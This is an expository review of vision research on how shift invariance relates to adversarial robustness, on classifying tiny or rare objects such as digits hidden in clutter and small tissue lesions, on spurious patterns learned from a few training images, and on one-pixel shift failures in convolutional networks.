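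These networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance, including depth, clean accuracy and training. Singla and colleagues ruled out batch normalisation (a rescaling of features during training) as the explanation for the gap in robustness, because VGG networks without it were still less robust than AlexNet. The comparison with transformers is even less conclusive. Two transformers had consistencies of 84% and 78%, and two ResNets with the same pretraining data had 87% and 88%. The transformers were much more robust, but a difference of a few points in consistency between the closest pair is a weak explanation for that. Transformers also differ from ResNets in relying on attention, and their robustness to faint changes does not show how robust they are to patches.

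Ten steps is a short attack, and an attack that stops too early makes a network look more robust than it is. But each step was a fifth of the limit, so ten steps could cross the whole permitted region. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues separately extended the attack from 10 steps to 100 on an adversarially trained VGG network, and accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 43.3%. That makes a large error less likely, but they did not run this check on AlexNet, fully connected networks or transformers.

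### When the convolutional network is more robust

Singla and colleagues then found that the ordering reverses on two data sets of one-dimensional signals, each 2,000 numbers long. In the first, each class consisted of n randomly chosen, mutually orthogonal vectors. In the second, one class contained sine and cosine waves with odd frequencies, and the other contained waves with even frequencies. The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example.

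| Data and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The convolutional network is less than half as robust as the fully connected one on the random vectors, but two to three times as robust on the waves. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the shifted copies of a class add no new directions to it. The shifts of a random vector spread over all 2,000 dimensions and can come much closer to the other class.

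The waves also have a mean of zero, so by the theorem on linear classifiers, no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the two classes. The convolutional network must have learned a nonlinear boundary, and that boundary was fairly robust. Shift invariance therefore does not always reduce robustness, even in simple experiments. The effect depends on how close the shifted copies of one class come to the other.

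Singla and colleagues used a third data set to test whether the number of dimensions or the margin matters more. They gave every vector in a class a shared component of strength p and trained only fully connected networks. Without the shared component, raising n from 50 to 200 reduced the average distance from 0.106 to 0.060. At p = 0.3, which guarantees a margin of at least 0.42, the distances for the same values of n were 0.181 and 0.170. The margin predicted robustness better than the dimension did, although Singla and colleagues call their conclusion tentative.

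### Models that ignore a change in the true label

The dot attack is sensitivity-based, meaning that it changes the model's prediction but not the true label. Jacobsen and colleagues studied the opposite failure in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where the attacker changes what the image shows but the prediction stays the same. They reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to these invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers were.

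In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain formally why a model that is robust within a fixed radius can still misread images. Suppose the smallest change that makes people read an image of a 3 as another digit has size ε*, while some larger change leaves it a 3. A model that keeps answering 3 for every change up to a radius ε above ε* must be wrong about the altered digit. If ε is below ε*, the guarantee doesn't cover the larger harmless change and the model may be wrong about that one, so no radius rules out both errors.

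This argument applies to any measure of distance under which some change that alters the label is smaller than some harmless change. It proves that a model with too large a radius must fail, but only that a model with a smaller radius can fail. Finding a distance that never has this flaw is as hard as solving the original task, because with such a distance one could classify every image perfectly by comparing it with a single example from each class.

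The conflict is acute for small objects when changes are measured by L2 distance. Turning a white dot black is a change of L2 size 2 in an image of any size. Spreading the same L2 distance evenly over a 224×224-pixel image changes each pixel by 0.009, or about one grey level. A model that ignores every change of L2 size 2 also ignores the dot's reversal. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the problem must arise in any data set with small objects, since a small L2 change is enough to cover them. They show a photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, next to one with invisible random noise of the same L2 size. A limit on each pixel's change, however, doesn't depend on how many pixels change. It protects a small object with strong contrast, but not a faint one, whatever its size.

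### What people saw

To test this, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as different digits. They chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which models then resisted fairly large changes. Their program took training images of other digits, rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them slightly, and selected the version closest to the original. In one attack, it copied only the groups of pixels that mattered for the new digit, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average in successful cases. In another, it moved every pixel towards the new digit by at most ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

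Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Attack | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels changed, automatic | 55% |
| ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so the new labels do not reflect general confusion about handwriting.

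The next table compares three models on the successful automatic attacks. Binary-ABS is a defence that models each digit class separately. Adversarial training means training on attacked images, here with ε = 0.3. Accuracy under ordinary attack uses the original labels, while agreement uses the labels that people gave the altered digits.

| Model | Accuracy under ordinary attack, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy under ordinary attack, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
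|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. The samples are small: only 21 automatic attacks succeeded at ε = 0.3, so the undefended model's 33% is seven of 21 digits. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained models with a range of ε values, and agreement with people fell as ε grew. Even models trained with ε below 0.1 agreed less than an undefended one. The formal argument does not predict harm at such small values, so this part of the trade-off is an experimental finding.

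They also tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, which means it is proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under every change within that limit. On all 100 automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label stays correct under every permitted change, including changes that turn a 3 into a 5.

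A model can do well on the ordinary test set even if its predictions don't respond to changes that reverse the true label. Tramèr and colleagues describe a task in which one feature, of strength ½, defines the true label, and another, of strength 1, tends to agree with it in the cleaned-up data. A model that uses only the second feature has high accuracy on that data even when an attacker may change each feature by 0.99. But changing the first feature by just over ½ reverses the true label, while the model's prediction stays the same. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is like the second feature, because it predicts the digit 8 better than it would in handwriting generally.

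Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the robust models agree with people more often, presumably because it weakened such accidental cues. Models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one. All the measurements come from MNIST, and ε = 0.3 is far above the 8/255 (about 0.03) that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite examples but report no measurements. In one example, a pattern with ε = 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain.

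### Shifts and rotations against small pixel changes

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, asked whether a network can withstand both random shifts or rotations and attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. Their theorem concerns artificial inputs. One feature matches the label with probability p. Each of the d other features is only weakly related to the label, with an average of 2/√d or −2/√d, depending on the label, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Together, these weak features allow about 97% accuracy. A random shift rearranges the d features, while an attacker who can change each one by 4/√d can reverse its relation to the label.

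If a classifier has accuracy s on randomly shifted inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

1 − s(1 − p)/p.

When p is close to one half, 80% accuracy on shifted inputs limits accuracy under attack to about 20%. When p = 0.9, the limit is 91%, which is hardly a restriction. The trade-off is therefore severe only when the classifier has to rely on the many weak features.

Kamath and colleagues also state a converse, that high accuracy under attack forces low accuracy on shifted inputs. But the supplement to *Can we have it all?* notes that an attacker in this task can reproduce the effect of any shift within the 4/√d limit. Accuracy on shifted inputs can therefore never be lower than accuracy under attack, so high accuracy under attack cannot occur with low accuracy on shifted inputs. The theorem proves that one classifier cannot always do well on both shifted and attacked inputs, but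 it does not show whether adversarial training harms invariance in real networks.

Their experiments test this directly. The table shows the accuracy of a VGG network on CIFAR-10, with random rotations of up to ±180 degrees and attacks at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Rotated images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotated images | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
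| Attacked images | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Attacked, then rotated | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotated, then attacked | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both together | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Both together, gradually harder | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |

The second round of training erased whichever kind of robustness the network had learned first. Training on both together preserved some of each but greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Making the rotations and attacks gradually harder improved both kinds of robustness and accuracy on unaltered images, so part of the decline under joint training came from the training method and was avoidable.

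Adversarial training alone hardly changed accuracy on rotated images, which was already poor. Smaller attacks and the share of predictions that stay the same give clearer evidence of a conflict. As Kamath and colleagues trained with wider rotations or shifts, robustness to pixel changes fell, and as they trained against larger pixel changes, predictions became less stable under rotations and shifts. They found both effects on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Their shifts fill the area left empty with black, and large ones push much of the object out of the frame, so they are a harder test than the circular shifts of Singla and colleagues.

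*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also reports that alternating between the two kinds of training helps. Its best jointly trained model still did worse than specialised models in every setting except an attack that combined both kinds of perturbation.

### Robust networks alias less

Aliasing is one of the main reasons convolutional networks are not fully shift-invariant. In *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) found that robust networks alias less than non-robust ones. If invariance were the main cause of fragility, one might expect the opposite.

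Their measure of aliasing compares two versions of each subsampled feature map. One is the network's own output at stride two. For the other, they compute the map at stride one, remove detail too fine for the coarser grid, and then subsample. The more the two versions differ in frequency content, the stronger the aliasing. Among WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, aliasing correlated negatively with accuracy under attack, with coefficients between −0.77 and −0.97 at the four places where the network subsamples.

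Much of this reflects the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In another comparison, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training had an aliasing score of 12.1 and 0% accuracy under a PGD attack, while one trained against PGD scored 6.3 and had 56.4% accuracy. But the network with the least aliasing, at 4.0, reached only 46.7% accuracy. Among networks with effective adversarial training, the aliasing score is a poor guide to which is most robust.

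Changes over time within one network are more informative. Training against a single-step attack, which takes little compute, often works for many rounds and then abruptly stops protecting against PGD. Grabinski and colleagues found that aliasing rose sharply at the same moment. In five training runs, stopping when aliasing had risen by about a third gave the same stopping point as testing directly with PGD. They chose that threshold by looking at such runs and don't claim that it works for other networks.

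A correlation does not show which way the influence runs, so experiments that remove aliasing are better evidence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, found that fixed architectural changes that reduce aliasing made classifiers more robust even without adversarial training. Combined with adversarial training, the changes improved robustness to L2 attacks with little or no loss of robustness to attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Grabinski and colleagues, in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022), replaced subsampling with an alias-free version and found that training against the single-step attack no longer collapsed. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) extends this method to remove the artefacts that can arise when a filter cuts off fine detail abruptly.

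These results contradict a general rule that more shift invariance means less robustness, since researchers first added anti-aliasing filters to convolutional networks to make predictions more stable under shifts. They do not contradict the dot theorem, because its attack changes every pixel by the same amount. This adds no fine detail, so removing aliasing would not stop it. Aliasing allows a different kind of attack by making fine detail look like coarse structure to the network. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) also links convolution to attacks that use fine detail, and attributes the link to the combination of weight sharing and small filters. The padding experiment cannot test this explanation, because its fully shift-invariant network had filters as large as the image.

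## Experiments with planted small and rare signals

The theorems assume artificial data and simple networks. Experimenters can keep some of the control that artificial data gives by planting a signal in real images. They then know how much of the image it covers and how many training images contain it.

### One digit among hundreds

Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019), in *Needles in Haystacks*, based their design on the *Where's Wally?* puzzle books. In their needle MNIST task, a network has to decide whether an image contains the digit 3. Half of the images contain one 3 at a random position among other handwritten digits, and the rest contain only other digits. Every digit keeps its original size of 28×28 pixels, so enlarging the canvas lowers the object-to-image ratio. Larger canvases also contain more of the other digits.

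| Canvas width in pixels | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-to-image ratio | 19.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.075% |
| Other digits beside the 3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms if 1% of other digits pass for a 3 | 3% | 6% | 23% | 64% | 98% |

For each ratio there are 11,276 training images and 4,040 test images. The labels say whether an image contains a 3, but not where.

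Pawlowski and colleagues modified ResNet-50 by replacing some 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, giving networks with receptive fields 9, 33 or 177 pixels wide. Each network ends in one of four kinds of global pooling: maximum, mean, logsumexp (a smooth approximation of the maximum) or soft attention (a weighted mean with learned weights). The three receptive field sizes, four kinds of pooling and four numbers of filters give 48 architectures. Pawlowski and colleagues ran every experiment with six random seeds.

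The best configuration, with max pooling and a 33-pixel receptive field, reached reasonable accuracy at ratios above about 0.3%. Below that, its accuracy was poor or no better than chance. This limit depends on the number of training images, which ranged from 1,400 to 22,552 in the tests. The largest training set reused the same handwritten 3s, so any gain from the final doubling came from new surroundings, not new examples of the signal. More data helped most at the smallest ratios, and the number of images needed for a given accuracy rose rapidly as the ratio fell. Lahoti and colleagues' upper bound for convolutional networks also grows with the number of patches.

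The last row of the table shows why distractors matter. It is calculated by assuming that the network mistakes 1% of other digits for a 3 and that one mistake causes a false alarm. On the largest canvas, keeping false alarms below 10% would require an error rate of about one digit in 3,800. Because the canvas and the number of digits grew together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a smaller ratio from that of more distractors. Enlarging the canvas without adding digits would separate them.

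Networks with more filters were more accurate, especially at small object-to-image ratios. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning to ignore the clutter. But extra filters did not improve accuracy when there were only about 3,000 training images. Networks with a 9-pixel receptive field, which covers only part of a digit, were clearly less accurate than those with fields of 33 or 177 pixels.

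At small ratios, many configurations failed to fit even the training images, despite extensive tuning. The same networks could memorise an equal number of images of Gaussian noise, so they had enough capacity and the difficulty lay in training. Networks with max pooling trained fastest and most reliably. With max pooling, a training step adjusts each filter through the position where it responds most strongly, whereas with mean pooling every position counts equally, and the 3 occupies very few of them. When comparing pooling methods, Pawlowski and colleagues scored runs that failed to fit the training data at chance accuracy, so part of max pooling's lead reflects easier training.

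Pawlowski and colleagues also tested a signal that was both small and rare. At a ratio of 1.2%, they reduced the share of training images with a 3 from one half to as little as 1%, or about 113 images. They showed the model the rarer class more often to compensate, but accuracy still fell as the classes became more unequal. Max and logsumexp pooling performed best.

Another group repeated the task with different architectures. *Weakly Supervised Faster-RCNN+FPN to classify animals in camera trap images* (2022) reports that Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies them, reached 76.83% accuracy at a ratio of 0.3% when combined with features at several scales. Pawlowski and colleagues' method gave very unstable results at that ratio. The limit therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data, but the detector still misclassified almost a quarter of the images,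 compared with half for guessing.

### Why tissue images favoured a different design

For needle CAMELYON, Pawlowski and colleagues cut crops 128, 256 and 512 pixels wide from microscope slides and tested whether networks could tell if they contained breast cancer metastases. Accuracy was reasonable when the lesion covered more than 1% of the crop, and poor or close to chance when it covered 0.1% to 1%. The best design differed from the one for digits, with the 9-pixel receptive field doing best overall and mean pooling and soft attention beating max pooling at the smallest lesion-to-crop ratios.

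Pawlowski and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the useful information in tissue is in its fine texture, and that wider receptive fields pick up accidental correlations. Texture could also explain the pooling result. A digit 3 is a distinctive shape in one place, so keeping only the strongest response removes the clutter. A lesion that covers 0.1% to 1% of a 512×512-pixel crop has 262 to 2,621 pixels, up to 32 times the area of a 9×9 window. Many positions may then respond weakly, and mean pooling can combine their evidence. Max pooling keeps only one response per filter, and a single odd patch of healthy tissue can produce a response just as strong.

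This would fit Boureau and colleagues' pooling statistics, but nobody tested it here, and it works less well for the 128-pixel crops, where the lesion has at most 164 pixels. The number of separate lesions is a stronger reason for caution.

| Crop width, lesion covering 0.1% to 1% | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions in the training set | 33 | 93 | 173 |
| Lesions in the test set | 5 | 9 | 11 |

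Each lesion supplied up to 50 crops, so the 550 positive test crops at the largest size come from only 11 lesions, all from one medical centre. If two pooling methods gave different answers on every crop of one lesion and agreed on all other crops, their accuracy on a balanced test set would differ by about 4.5 percentage points. If the test set had only five lesions, the difference would be about 10 points. The ranking of pooling methods on tissue is therefore much less certain than the ranking on digits.

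A shortage of lesions cannot by itself explain the drop below 1%, because the networks did reasonably well on crops at least half filled by a lesion after training on only 20 to 27 such lesions.

### Choosing where to look

When the object is tiny, a network that processes the whole image at full resolution uses almost all its computation on background. Kong and Henao (2021) proposed the Zoom-In network in *Efficient Classification of Very Large Images with Tiny Objects*. It selects small regions and classifies the image from those alone.

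For tissue crops 1,024 pixels wide, the Zoom-In network starts with a copy at a quarter of the resolution. A small attention network gives every location a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The Zoom-In network draws 30 locations at random in proportion to these weights and examines the area around each one at half resolution. A second attention network then selects a 32×32-pixel region within each area. Only these regions, at most 2.9% of the crop's pixels, go through the feature extractor at full resolution. The classifier receives an average of their features.

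Training needs only a label for the whole image. In a further training step, the network learns to classify regions with low attention weights in images that contain cancer as healthy. This encourages the attention networks to give the lesion a high weight.

The table compares the methods on crops where a lesion covers 0.1% to 1% of the area. BagNet is the type of convolutional network that Pawlowski and colleagues used. One-stage sampling selects regions without the intermediate step.

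| Method | Accuracy | Operations, billions | Peak memory, Mb | Time, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 70.0% | 222.72 | 3,914.81 | 12.90 |
| One-stage sampling | 72.5% | 1.66 | 37.97 | 9.27 |
| Zoom-In, small feature network | 76.0% | 0.52 | 11.78 | 10.20 |
| Zoom-In, ResNet feature network | 78.1% | 0.84 | 14.22 | 11.42 |

The savings in memory and computation are much larger than the gain in accuracy. The smaller Zoom-In network uses about 330 times less memory and 430 times fewer operations than BagNet, but it runs only about a fifth faster because extracting the regions takes time. Even the best version misclassifies more than one crop in five.

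Selection also depends on how much detail the low-resolution copy keeps. A lesion covering 0.1% of the crop is about 32 pixels across, but only about 8 pixels across at a quarter of the resolution. If it looks like healthy tissue at that size, the first stage has no basis for selecting its location. Kong and Henao used a finer first view for this data set than for another tissue data set to avoid losing such detail.

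Their road-scene experiment tested recognition of speed-limit signs in 960×1,280-pixel images. Shrinking the images to half resolution lowered the score of EfficientNet-B0, a compact conventional convolutional network, from 79.1% to 65.9%. The Zoom-In network reached 92.6%, but two one-stage methods reached 90.5% and 91.7%, so most of the improvement came from selecting regions and little from the second stage.

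On complete slides with billions of pixels, the better Zoom-In network scored 82.6% when trained without lesion outlines and 90.8% when trained with them. The best competing method without outlines scored 81.1%, a difference of about two slides in a test set of 130. The much larger gain from outlines, 8.2 points, suggests that finding the lesion was still a major difficulty. Without outlines, the attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the share of each region that was cancerous. Many regions were therefore poorly ranked, although Kong and Henao describe the agreement as good.

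### Tiny objects in 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of systems that assign several labels to each image, identifies objects smaller than 32×32 pixels as a major bottleneck. It finds that models that divide the image into patches, such as vision transformers, do better on these objects. These models differ from convolutional networks in other ways, so the comparison does not show that convolution causes the weakness. *TOGBench* (2026) attributes the difficulty of detecting tiny objects to their few pixels, which carry little information about appearance and are hard to distinguish from the background.

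*Small Object Detection* (2025), another survey, reports that small objects are commonly defined as those covering less than 1% of the image area. It also describes objects under 30×30 pixels in a 2,048×2,048 image as less than 1.5% of the image, but that percentage compares side lengths. A 30×30 object covers about 0.02% of the image area.

Detectors now train on objects well below the limit in needle MNIST. According to *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025), the AI-TOD collection of aerial images contains 700,621 objects with an average size of 12.8 pixels. In an image 800 pixels wide, an object that size has an object-to-image ratio of about 0.026%. But the training data include the locations of all the objects, about 25 per image, which removes much of the search that made needle MNIST hard. Even with this help, *RS-TinyNet* (2025)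 reports that Faster R-CNN and two YOLO models tend to miss objects and raise false alarms in dense scenes. That paper introduces a competing detector, and these failures help make the case for it.

Newer benchmarks set similar search tasks for models that answer questions about images. *VisualNeedle* (2026) has 300 questions about crowded scenes such as streets, shelves and maps. For 99% of the questions, the region that holds the answer covers at most 1% of the image. *Rethinking Multi-Image Re-Representation in Multi-Image Understanding* (2026) includes speed-limit signs 22 to 44 pixels long in a 2,048×2,048 image, where each covers at most 0.05% of the area.

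### A pattern in a handful of training images

Needle MNIST usually has a 3 in half of its training images, so the signal is small but common. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) studied rare signals in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, such as the zeros in MNIST, and tested whether the network learned to associate the pattern with that class. The association is spurious because the pattern has nothing to do with what makes a digit a zero.

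For MNIST and a set of clothing pictures, each with 60,000 training images, they added the pattern to between 0 and 5,000 images and trained fully connected networks. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, they went up to 1,000 and trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. They measured the association with a spurious score, the share of test images x for which

f(x with the pattern) − f(x) > 0.1,

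where f is the predicted probability of the target class. If the pattern raises the probability that a 7 is a zero from 2% to 15%, the image counts towards the score, although the network may still label it a 7.

One to three examples were enough to raise the score for the strongest pattern, random noise that covered the whole image. The rise between zero and three examples was significant in all six combinations of data set and target class. Accuracy on unaltered MNIST images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all runs, so ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the effect. When Yang and colleagues added the patterns to test images from other classes, accuracy began to fall further after about 10 to 100 training examples.

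Patterns spread over the whole image generally had higher scores than small local ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks may learn dispersed patterns more easily, but their dispersed patterns were also stronger. On CIFAR-10, the strongest small pattern changed an image by an average L2 distance of 4.34, while the noise patterns changed it by 7.72 to 23.20. Across all patterns, this distance correlated with the average score at 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the data set. A fair comparison would need local and dispersed patterns that change the image by the same L2 distance.

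Natural backgrounds can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues removed photographs with one type of setting, such as autumn scenes, from a collection, then restored a few from a single object class. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet then assigned objects of other classes in that setting to this class more often. Ten examples had a significant effect in five of nine trials. These settings affect much of the picture, so the signals were rare but not small.

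### Why so few examples suffice, and what removes the effect

Yang and colleagues also analysed linear regression with labels of +1 and −1, where a share γ of one class carries the pattern. Solving their equations for small γ gives the amount by which the pattern shifts the output:

shift ≈ c · (γ/2) · S² / (σ² + λ).

Here S is the L2 size of the pattern, σ² is the ordinary variation along the pattern's direction, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The factor c lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the genuine features predict the label well. With S² = 25, γ = 0.0001 and no weight decay, the shift is 0.125c if σ² is 0.01, but only 0.00125c if σ² is 1. A rare pattern can therefore have a large effect if little else in the data varies in the same direction. Yang and colleagues call the change near γ = 0 a phase transition, though the rise in the formula is steep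 but continuous.

Two remedies follow from the formula. Adding random noise to the training images increases σ², and weight decay increases λ. In the experiments, when their strength was well chosen, both lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither removed the association completely. Limiting the size of the gradient at each training step did not help unless it also reduced accuracy.

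Yang and colleagues don't claim that their linear analysis carries over to neural networks. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) supports this caution. It found that two-layer networks kept significant spurious correlations even with almost no regularisation, contrary to its result for linear regression. Its experiments did not specifically test rare patterns.

Deleting the examples after training was even less effective. After the original 70 rounds of training, Yang and colleagues trained the model for another 70 without the altered images. They also tried influence functions, which estimate how the model would differ if it had never seen certain examples. Both methods left the spurious score roughly unchanged. Retraining from scratch without the altered images would avoid the association, but this requires knowing which images to remove. Differential privacy adds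 noise during training to guarantee a limit on each example's influence, but it often reduces accuracy considerably.

### Missing a common signal and learning a rare one

Pawlowski and colleagues' networks could fail to learn a signal present in more than 5,000 training images, whereas Yang and colleagues' networks learned one from three images. The two tasks also differ in many other ways.

| | Needle MNIST | Added pattern on MNIST |
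|---|---|---|
| Position | random | fixed |
| Appearance | handwriting varies | identical each time |
| Distractors | 2 to 400 other digits | no similar patterns |
| Role | the only clue to the label | added to an image that already shows its class |
| Measure | correct label | probability rises by more than 0.1 |
| Network | convolutional | fully connected |

All these differences make the added pattern easier to learn or its effect easier to detect. The architecture matters because a fully connected network can give large weights directly to the pixels where a fixed pattern appears. Yang and colleagues saw this in the first layer of a network trained with a small pattern in the top left corner, where the weights on those pixels grew as the number of altered images increased.

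When Yang and colleagues compared architectures using their strongest small pattern, the contrast with needle MNIST largely disappeared. Only the fully connected networks learned the pattern from fewer than 100 examples. A convolutional network on the same data needed somewhat more, and ResNets and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 did not learn it. Yang and colleagues propose that networks more sensitive to individual pixels learn small patterns more readily, but their measurements contradict this, since the fully connected networks were the least sensitive to missing pixels and the quickest to learn the pattern.

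The results for ResNets and VGG16 come from a different data set, and training included random shifts and flips, which can move a pattern or cut off part of it at the edge. Yet ResNet-20 learned the strong full-image noise from at most three examples with the same kind of shifts, so rarity alone doesn't explain why the ResNets missed the small pattern. Its size, its lower strength and the cropping are all possible causes, and the experiments don't separate them.

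## Tests that shift the image by a few pixels

The experiments with planted digits and lesions averaged accuracy over many positions, so they could not show whether a network that detects an object in one position would still detect it one pixel away. Shift tests compare a network's predictions for the same image before and after a small shift. Most of these tests, including Singla and colleagues', measure shift consistency.

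### How a one-pixel spike disappears

Suppose a filter responds only when a tiny object lies exactly under its centre, so its feature map contains a single spike of height 1. The next layer has a stride of two and keeps only the odd positions.

| Feature map, positions 1 to 8 | Values kept | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
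| 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

When the object moves from position 3 to position 4, this filter passes on nothing. In two dimensions, the layer keeps the spike only if its row and column are both odd, which is true of one position in four. A large object usually produces a broader response, part of which falls on positions the layer keeps.

Each further layer with a stride of two doubles the distance between samples. After five such layers, the samples are 32 pixels apart, so only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically are sure to preserve the final features. These make up one in 1,024 shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, report a distance of 60 pixels in InceptionResNetV2, a very deep network, so only one in 3,600 shifts is sure to preserve its final features.

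They also prove that the sum of the subsampled values is the same for every shift if the samples are close enough to capture the finest detail in the feature map, which requires at least two samples per cycle. A one-pixel spike contains the finest detail a map can hold, so it violates this condition at any stride above one.

A network could still learn to avoid such spikes. Training normally uses random crops, so the network receives the same object at many offsets, which may encourage smoother responses. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens.

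### Failure rates for a single pixel

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using four kinds of one-pixel change. In the crop protocol, they cut a random square from the photograph and resized it to the network's input size, then repeated this with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. In the black-surround protocol, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random in a black 224×224 frame and moved it by one pixel. In the third protocol, they filled the surround with colours blended from the photograph instead of black. In the fourth, they kept the photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

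The table shows the share of images whose predicted label changed under the first two protocols. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that provide separately trained versions of the same architectures.

| Network | Crop | Black surround |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

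The often-quoted 30% failure rate is for the worst combination of network and protocol, and ordinary crops gave much lower rates. The two versions of ResNet-50 also have failure rates on crops that differ by a factor of more than two, so the architecture alone does not determine the rate.

A one-pixel change altered the label more often when the embedded photograph was smaller. At about 220 pixels, close to the size used in training, the label changed in roughly 10% of cases. At about 100 pixels, it changed in about 30% of cases for the more modern networks. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the networks' unfamiliarity with subjects at the smaller size. ImageNet's photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, and most of the pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of faces. A network can fit such data without becoming invariant for terriers of other sizes.

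This explanation was tested by measuring how closely each photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, according to ResNet-50's features. Among images from the crop protocol, the only ones compared, the failure rate was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical. Small objects and rare ones are thus both at a disadvantage, since a distant object in an unusual setting has few close neighbours in the training data. But the measure covers the whole image, so it can't separate the effect of the object's size from that of its surroundings.

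Training a ResNet-50 on shrunken, shifted CIFAR-10 images made it more stable on images of that kind but had little benefit outside the range used in training. A small network with no subsampling was perfectly invariant on CIFAR-10, even for image sizes absent from its training data, and was about as accurate as the version with subsampling. However, removing all subsampling requires too much computation to be practical for large images.

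### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, proposed a remedy that requires less computation. Max pooling with a stride of two is the same as taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every other result. Zhang added a blur between these two steps.

Max pooling over pairs turns the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. A smoother method takes the maximum of every overlapping pair, averages each maximum with its neighbours using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and then keeps every second value. This gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. Both outputs have a mean of 0.75, whereas the means were 0.5 and 1 without the averaging.

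On ImageNet, blurs two, three and five pixels wide raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which Zhang had not expected because blurring removes information.

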